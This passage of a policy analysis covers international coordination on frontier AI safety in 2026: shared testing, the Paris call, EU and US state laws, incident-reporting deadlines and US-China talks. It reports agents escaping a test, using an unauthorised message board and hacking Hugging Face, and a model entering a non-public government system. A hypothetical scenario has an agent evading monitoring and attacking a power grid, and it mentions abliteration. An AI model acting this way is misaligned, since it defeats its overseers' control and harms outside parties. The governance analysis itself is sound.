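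Governments could make some use of each other's results even without identical tests. If one institute shows that a model can carry out a dangerous task, the finding stands even if a second institute fails to reproduce it, because the second may have used worse prompts. A low score is weaker evidence, since better prompts or more attempts might raise it. States could therefore accept one another's warnings more readily than assurances that a model is safe. Mutual recognition in trade mostly concerns assurances, which are harder to trust in AI.

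The July 2026 guidance is a useful start, but it mainly covers automated tests of ability that use existing questions. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, and does not explain how to interpret results. It would therefore have done little to settle the dispute over Fable 5, which concerned a way to bypass a model's safeguards. At their meeting in Seoul that month, the members chose agents as a priority for further guidance.

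### States with their own models

A state with a leading AI company can contribute a lot to the network, including skilled engineers and, if the company agrees, early access to its models. Even in the exercise the United States did not join, the other members used its institute's version of the Cybench puzzles. States without a frontier model can also be useful. Singapore helped lead all three exercises and ran most of the tests in the second, largely because the models were already available to the public, many of them with open weights.

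States with leading AI companies also have more sensitive information to protect. Competitors could discover for themselves most of what tests of released models reveal. Tests before release would give governments more time to act, but could expose trade secrets, unknown software flaws or ways around safeguards. A government might also hesitate to publish a poor result for a national company in which it had invested. New sovereign AI projects would therefore probably give the network more expertise, but not necessarily more information about the most dangerous models.

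The joint exercises offer only weak evidence on whether governments protect their own companies. The United States led the first exercise and missed the third, but one absence does not show that it was protecting its companies. France took part in testing Mistral's model, but anyone could have tested it without French help.

China's absence matters less for released models than for unreleased ones. Members can test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but they cannot examine models that Chinese companies are still developing. Chinese institutes also have no part in choosing the network's methods. Some Chinese researchers, including those who worked with Qiao and colleagues, also want comparable tests, but they do not speak for the Chinese government.

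### How the cryptography findings travelled

The most sensitive safety information can go to one government first instead of being shared through a joint test. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says they told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or describe their methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat.

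The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. On 2 December, three days before the public announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer standards. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect those standards.

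Secrecy made sense because a full description could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. The public notice was still useful, since a government can move to the newer standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. But governments without the details could not check the claim or work out which of their systems to repair first, so they had to trust the companies and the US and British governments.

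Where the companies were based and whom Washington trusted determined the order in which governments learned of the weaknesses. Membership of the testing network gave no right to the information. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies and governments plan far more for preventing harm than for responding to it together. He proposes a register in which companies, government agencies and operators of essential services would record in advance what they would do in specific emergencies. The register could specify which foreign governments to warn and how soon, though states would still have to agree on who could read it.

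If more countries had their own AI developers, several would be more likely to discover such a weakness independently. They might not warn one another, because a government could use a secret flaw in cryptography to read other countries' communications. A country with its own frontier model would depend less on the US government for a warning, but other countries could not count on it to warn them.

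## The Paris call of November 2026, and the laws and standards behind it

Britain learned about the cryptographic weaknesses because the US government chose to brief it. A month earlier, on 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies had promised in Paris to work on a more regular system of warnings, along with common tests and independent evaluation. Their declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, is voluntary. The binding rules come from the European Union and a few US states, and apply to some companies that did not sign.

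### What the signatories promised

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) contains three commitments. The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over AI. The signatories expect the network of testing institutes to help make results comparable.

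The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarks and stress test results. Scores would be much easier to compare if the format included the number of attempts and the grading method. But the signatories did not define "non-sensitive", and they are most likely to withhold results about the most dangerous abilities.

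In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. The specific promise for developers is weaker, because they agree to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company could therefore argue that it already does enough.

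Developers also promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. That wording excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Developers only acknowledge the risk of abliteration, a technique that edits a model's weights so it no longer refuses harmful requests. Governments recognise that laws should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

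The third commitment is to share information and build early warning systems. The signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in exchanging timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and warning signs of serious harm. They promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not to set up a permanent body. Governments commit more firmly to giving whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

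The call sets no deadlines or penalties, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The call also sets no common limit on acceptable risk, so two signatories could run the same test, publish the same result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

### Who signed, and who did not

Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories:

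- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Domyn, Synthesia and Black Forest Labs
- **Civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits Sakana AI without explanation.

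The published texts also differ by one word. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, while the Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The difference has no legal effect, but verification means checking one another's compliance, which states find harder to agree on than almost anything else in the text.

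The United States and China did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussions. According to CSET's figures, the two countries have about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers also did not sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the call covers some of the American share.

More governments had backed a broader appeal in September, which the Paris text cites. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

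The Paris call contains no such institution. Only five of those 20 countries had signed it by 10 November, and Germany, Spain, Singapore and Kenya were among those that had not. The call remains open, so they may have needed more time.

### The UN meetings

The Paris text also cites a UN Security Council meeting of 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test, coordinated through a message board they did not have permission to use, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI and Hugging Face later signed the Paris call.

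Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports several proposals that resemble the Paris commitments. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

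Some governments were more reluctant. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's representative argued that states should decide on controls at the national level (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

The UN also has an independent scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first findings, published on 1 July, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Days later, governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting previewed in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Britain wants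 to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

### Which laws apply in December 2026

A company can ignore a declaration, but it must obey the law wherever it sells. If several large markets have similar requirements, a developer may find it cheapest to follow one set of procedures everywhere. The rules could then become a shared standard without a treaty.

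| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Evaluate the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers |
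| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

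The Act describes these duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, but both have legal duties in Europe under the Act, and Google has also accepted the code's detailed methods.

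SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same revenue threshold and has opened registration for these companies, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

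California's computing threshold may already be too high. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took less computing to train than the threshold requires. California also counts later fine-tuning, which might bring some of them above it. If it doesn't, some of the most capable models in the world would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, though probably not outside the European one.

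The penalties differ even more. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a European fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. A large developer would therefore have a much stronger financial reason to build its procedures around the European rules.

### Whether federal law may override the states

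Congress can override state laws under the US Constitution, but opponents of state AI rules have struggled to get it to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such rules from a budget bill. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but one that President Trump signed in December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for federal legislation to replace them.

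Congress was still considering AI bills in October 2026. Anthropic had circulated a draft bill there that would have overridden some state laws, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A federal law could help other countries by giving them one American authority to deal with instead of several. But if Congress overrode the state rules and replaced them with only voluntary commitments, foreign governments would have no American requirements to recognise.

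### Technical standards

Laws often leave the details to technical standards. The main international standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which covers how an organisation manages AI. To meet it, a company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An independent body can then certify the company. The certificate only covers the company's procedures, so a certified company could still release a model that helps with cyberattacks.

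The EU wants its own standards because the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers how an organisation manages its own objectives and risks. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the EU standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

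The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and their first draft standard for the Act, on quality management, reached public consultation that October. These standards cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. For frontier models, the code of practice serves in place of a European standard until one exists.

### One incident, several reports

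Suppose a large developer has signed the European code and sells the same model in the EU, California and New York. An agent running the model escapes the developer's control, hides its actions from the developer's monitoring and breaks into an electricity company's systems. It damages equipment beyond repair, and a person dies in the resulting power cut. The developer establishes all of this at 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. Assume all three laws apply.

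| Who must be told | Deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable public safety or law enforcement authority, under California's law | 9:00, Tuesday 2 March | 24 hours, but only if there is still an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Wednesday 3 March | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
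| New York's oversight office for frontier developers | 9:00, Thursday 4 March | 72 hours |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March | 15 days |

The European code sets different deadlines for different harms. If the person had died without any damage to infrastructure, the developer would have had ten days. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

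In practice, the developer might learn the facts gradually, and the reporting periods would then start at different times. The European period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, California's when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's when the developer determines that an incident occurred. A slow internal investigation could therefore delay the New York report.

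California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Under the European code, the developer must report much more, including the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, evidence of the model's role, its response, and an analysis of the cause. The developer must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

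One report could serve both the EU and California in this case. The European version would already contain most of what California needs, and the developer could add the legal reasons and the line about internal use. If the developer sent this report to everyone by 3 March, it would meet every deadline except the 24-hour deadline for continuing danger. Illinois could receive the same report if the incident fell under its law.

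The harder problem is that the laws define an incident differently. Suppose spies steal the model's weights and nobody is hurt. The European code requires the developer to report the theft within five days. California's definition covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so the state might never learn of it.

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face raises a similar difficulty. If the model were already on sale in the EU, the developer would probably have to report a serious breach there within five days. In California, if nobody was hurt, the duty to report could depend on whether the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about that. A common form would save companies some paperwork, but governments would receive the same warnings only if they also agreed on definitions,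 as Bengio proposed.

### How close anyone is to mutual recognition

No government yet accepts another's safety evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own requirements. The AI Act provides some of the legal groundwork by allowing testing bodies outside the EU to certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this does not extend to evaluations of frontier models.

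In another version of the idea, SB 53 lets California designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies California's reporting duty, even if the federal rule doesn't require a report to the state. The provision covers only federal rules, but legislators could write a similar one for EU rules.

The ISO certificates come closest in practice. National accreditation bodies check the companies that issue them and recognise one another's accreditations under international arrangements, so a customer in Japan can have some confidence in a certificate issued in Britain. This works because the certificate covers management procedures, which auditors already know how to examine. The methods for evaluating dangerous abilities are less settled.

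Incident reports would be easier to start with than safety evaluations. California could accept a copy of a European report without having to trust Europe's judgement that a model was safe, and could still investigate for itself. The governments would need a common form, compatible definitions and rules for protecting confidential information. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but a foreign authority would want to know who else in the United States might read its copy.

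Recognizing evaluations would require much more. The authorities would have to agree on the tests, check the competence of each other's evaluators and give those evaluators enough access to unreleased models. They would also need a way to suspend recognition if an evaluator proved unreliable. Under the Paris signatories' phrase "established or recognized", a government could adopt a foreign standard but would not have to. The 2004 agreement on GPS and Galileo was firmer about trade, since it required each side to publish the information manufacturers needed to use its open signals.

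### Whether a home-grown model weakens the rules

A government with a domestic AI company may want to protect it from costly rules. The AI Act negotiations offer some evidence of this. In November 2023, late in the process, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and both companies had warned that strict rules would hold back European developers.

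The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The final Act contains binding rules for general-purpose models, but it exempts open-weight models from some of these rules unless the models pose systemic risk. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined leaders of other large European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. Mistral still signed the code of practice that summer, while Meta, an American company, refused.

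In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products. Competitiveness was a large part of the argument for the delay.

But the revision is weak evidence that governments were protecting home-grown frontier models, because it left the main duties for those models in place. The postponed rules mostly affect companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, such as hiring or medical care. The Commission also had a practical reason to delay them because the technical standards were not ready. It proposed giving the AI Office more power to supervise products built on general-purpose models, and the May agreement added a ban on AI that makes sexual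 images of people without their consent.

American pressure is another possible explanation for the delay. The Trump administration had attacked European digital rules and threatened tariffs over them. A government that relies on foreign models may soften its rules to avoid upsetting its suppliers or their home government, so a domestic alternative could also make it easier to keep the rules strict.

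California was the first state to pass a law like SB 53, even though it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so hosting the leading companies does not rule out regulation. Their presence may still have affected how strict the law was. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully and to undergo annual audits. Illinois, which has no comparable group of frontier companies, has now made audits mandatory.

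The EU may soon face a more direct conflict of interest. It awarded the EUROPA consortium computing time, perhaps one or two thousand chips for a year. On the same assumptions as the EFAI estimate, that is roughly 1.3 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If EUROPA used most of that for one model, the model would cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and its open weights would not exempt it. The Commission would then have to enforce its strictest rules on a model it had chosen and supplied with computing power.

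## Talks between the United States and China on AI

The United States and China, which did not sign the Paris call, have negotiated directly instead. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI and promised a channel for warning each other about incidents. In November they discussed safeguards and military AI. The two governments describe the 2026 agreements differently, and most of the practical details are still missing.

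### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. No second round of talks followed.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, during a summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudence in developing military AI. Both governments published the commitment in almost the same words.

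Neither side gave up much, because a system that could launch missiles on its own would endanger the state that owned it. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, so the main new element was China's agreement.

The statement provides no way to check compliance, and the software in nuclear command centres is a closely guarded secret. It also leaves both states free to use AI to analyse radar and satellite data. A president with a few minutes to respond to a false warning from such a system would still formally be in control.

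### The Washington summit of September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks on the weekend before Xi's state visit to the United States, which ran from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent wanted the two governments to agree on the main risks, among which he named AI agents that escape control and non-state attackers. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in at Hugging Face, and said that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they chose.

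The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on 25 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the fact sheet's announcement of a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The next exchange would take place by November, and the two countries would open a channel for "SI incidents". According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

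The Chinese government did not use the new term. Chinese state television published eight outcomes of the visit, the seventh of which is an "artificial intelligence" dialogue with a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses the same wording in English. Even Trump speaks of artificial intelligence in Xinhua's account of the White House talks.

The name could affect which accidents governments report. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, although the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the model involved was not capable enough to count. The Chinese wording makes that argument harder to make, but neither government has published a definition.

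The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although a serious AI incident might well require both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

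Trump and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report.

Afterwards Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day he told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

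Bessent described a second agreement, on military AI, in a television interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions".

If the promise is that a human must take part in every military decision, neither state could use a weapon that chooses its own targets, but if it covers only major operations, a commander could approve an attack and let software decide each strike. Bessent's later remarks in the interview support the narrower reading, since he repeated that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

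Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting confirms neither agreement and does not mention guardrails or military decisions. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. "Super intelligence" appears once, when Trump lists it with farm products and energy as a field for cooperation.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
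|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", by agreement of both leaders | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Next round of the dialogue | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Tests before release | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | No mention |
| Guardrails | Trump: both leaders want at least a minimum | No mention |
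| Military AI | Bessent: humans involved in major operations | Xi: AI under human control, with no mention of armed forces |

The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the 2024 statement but is less well documented. Both governments published the 2024 commitment, while the 2026 military promise rests on one American official's account of a private conversation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

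### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 17 November the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin a week later, after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks after it mention a separate session.

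Officials may have held talks on AI during the summit itself. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet about AI in Shenzhen. Bessent travelled there with Trump, and He Lifeng, with whom he had discussed AI that month, attended the leaders' meeting along with Foreign Minister Wang Yi. But neither government has published a list of participants, an agenda or a result for such a session.

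There is no public evidence that the incident channel works either. In mid-November, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were setting up. Neither government has named the office that would send or receive a warning, or announced a test message.

### What the channel still has to define

An accident from June 2026 shows what is missing. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, a model entered parts of an Australian government service for health statistics that were not open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any individual's records. Suppose the service had been Chinese. The two governments would have had to settle at least four questions:

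- **What counts as an incident?** The model entered a foreign government's system without permission, but did no known damage. Bessent speaks only of "serious" incidents.
- **Who reports it?** OpenAI would probably know first. American reporting duties come mainly from states such as California, so Washington might learn of the intrusion late or not at all.
- **How fast?** Bessent wants prompt warnings, but nobody has published a deadline. The two to fifteen days that European rules allow would be far too slow if Chinese officials were already deciding how to respond to an attack.
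- **What happens next?** The Chinese government might want the model's activity logs, or a promise to shut the model down. Neither side has said what the recipient of a warning may ask for.

Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A warning may not remove that danger, because a state that had deliberately hacked its rival could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. The recipient would therefore want proof. Good proof might include the model's instructions and a record of what it did, but this evidence could also reveal how capable the model is.

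The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in stages. In 1963 they agreed on a direct line and specified its equipment and cable route. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. That threshold was vague too, but officials knew from it which kind of event to report. A nuclear explosion is also much easier to recognise than a dangerous AI incident.

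Even a well-designed channel fails if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel could fail in the same way during a wider dispute, when the two governments would need it most.

### Chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the best American chip China can buy is still Nvidia's H200, and only with a licence. He added that Chinese companies have ordered few because China is trying to build its own.

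In an editorial on 12 November, the state newspaper China Daily had accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Bessent sees no contradiction, arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. His argument would make chip controls a safety measure.

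The controls need not prevent a warning system, just as American restrictions on BeiDou did not prevent the 2017 statement on civil navigation signals. Either side could warn the other about an escaped agent without disclosing how many chips it has.

Limits on training would be much harder to reconcile with the controls. To check such a limit, inspectors would need to know where the large clusters of chips are and what they are being used for. A Chinese company that had smuggled in chips, or rented them through an intermediary, would have a strong reason to hide this, because the United States could use the information to cut off its supply. Each time the United States tightens the rules, China has reason to hide more of its computing power, and another reason to build chips that the United States can neither count nor withhold.

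### China's proposal for a world organisation

China also wants a wider forum. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It would coordinate rules and technical standards and help developing countries use AI. Xi promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit and called again for more cooperation on AI when China hosted the summit in 2026.

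The American government published its own AI strategy three days before Li's speech, partly to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set rules for AI. The White House has since come to oppose global governance of AI in general, so the United States is unlikely to join an organisation based in Shanghai.

The proposal could appeal to governments that have no frontier developer and resent depending on American companies, especially since Chinese companies already offer them open-weight models. But if China's partners adopted one set of tests and America's partners another, a developer's results in one group might be of little use to the other. The UN committee on navigation systems avoided such a split because every owner of a system belonged to it.

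A private bilateral channel works whether or not the two governments belong to the same international organisation. The Trump administration seems more comfortable with the bilateral format, since it can exchange warnings with China without accepting rules that other countries helped to write.

### Which safety research rivals can share

Officials on both sides have reason to fear that cooperation on safety will help the other side build stronger AI. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger depends on the subject. They assess whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to cause harm. They find that methods for verifying what an AI developer has done may be suitable for cooperation, as may shared protocols for work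 such as testing a model or handling an incident.

Consider a method for checking that a developer has reported a training run truthfully. The developer saves a record of the run in many segments and commits to the record by publishing a short digital fingerprint of it, so that any later change would show. An inspector then picks some segments at random and repeats the calculations. If the developer has falsified 5% of the segments and the inspector checks 50, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

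*1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.*

Research on this method does well on all three criteria. It doesn't make any model more capable, because it only checks calculations that someone has already done. American and Chinese researchers could develop it on small public models without disclosing anything about their secret ones. Each side might still worry that the other would hide a weakness in the shared software, but each could inspect the code and build its own copy. Using the method on a frontier model would be a bigger step, since the segments could expose training data and techniques.

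Joint research on how to get the best hacking performance from a model would fail the same test. Evaluators need such techniques, but the instructions and tools that raise a model's score in a hacking evaluation would also help in a real attack, so the research would advance a dangerous capability. The results would reveal how strong each country's models are, and perhaps unpatched software flaws. Experts given access to the rival country's models could also look for ways to steal or sabotage them.

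Some subjects fall between these cases, and two rivals could share them in part. For instance, they could agree on how many attempts a hacking test should allow and how to count successes, while each keeps its own tasks and prompts secret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hold back even those.

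By the same criteria, safety research as a whole is too broad a subject for an agreement. A method that makes a model follow its developer's instructions more reliably may reduce accidents, but it also makes the model more useful to an army. The two governments may therefore find it hard to share some of the research most relevant to keeping AI under human control, which both leaders say they want.

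### How far the two states have come

The United States and China have agreed to start on the second of the four levels of safety coordination, incident reporting and crisis channels, but have not shown that they can carry it out. At the first level, common tests, there is only Bessent's expectation that the two countries will exchange methods. They have no common requirements for developers, the third level. Their statements on nuclear weapons and military AI concern the fourth level, limits on use, but neither side can verify those limits.

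This may be a real start, because the two governments now discuss AI regularly, have senior officials responsible for it, and have frequent occasions to meet. Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, told Chinese state radio that the dialogue would give global AI governance "dual-engine" leadership. The Geneva talks of 2024 were not followed by a second round, but this time both governments set a month for the next one. Cooperation on navigation signals also began with vague promises, and the formal dialogue on those signals took more than three years to produce a joint statement.

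The sceptical case is that the United States and China have agreed on little except to talk. They do not use the same name for the technology, and Trump's guardrails have no content. The one deadline they set has passed without a public account of a meeting. Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step, but points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Trump's hostility to regulation makes that unlikely for now.

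The sceptics are right about what exists in early December 2026. Neither government had to reveal a secret in the navigation talks, an advantage the AI talks lack. But a vague promise to warn each other is better than none, because officials can now ask for a contact and a procedure without first persuading their leaders that the subject is legitimate. The two governments could each name an office, agree on two or three kinds of event that always require a call, and send a test message. None of this would require a settlement on chips or on the organisation in Shanghai. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

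## Whether more developers make safety harder to agree

The United States and China have struggled to agree even on a name for the technology, so having more governments with frontier projects could easily make agreement harder. The effect depends largely on how close the new projects come to the leaders and on what governments want to agree on. In most formal models of AI races built by economists and political scientists, an extra developer near the frontier makes the race more dangerous. A national project that is years behind has a different effect.

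### How competition reduces safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability *1 − s*.

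A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s − d*. Winning that way is worth at most *s − d* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *(1 − e)s*. The runner-up therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

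*(1 − e)s ≥ s − d*, which simplifies to *s ≤ d/e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *d/e*, or full safety if the gap *d* is larger than *e*.

Now suppose that *e* = 1 and that each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random from the range 0 to 1. The teams divide this range into *n + 1* intervals with the same average length, so the expected gap between the top two is *1/(n + 1)*. The leader's safety equals that gap, which makes the expected risk of disaster

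*1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).*

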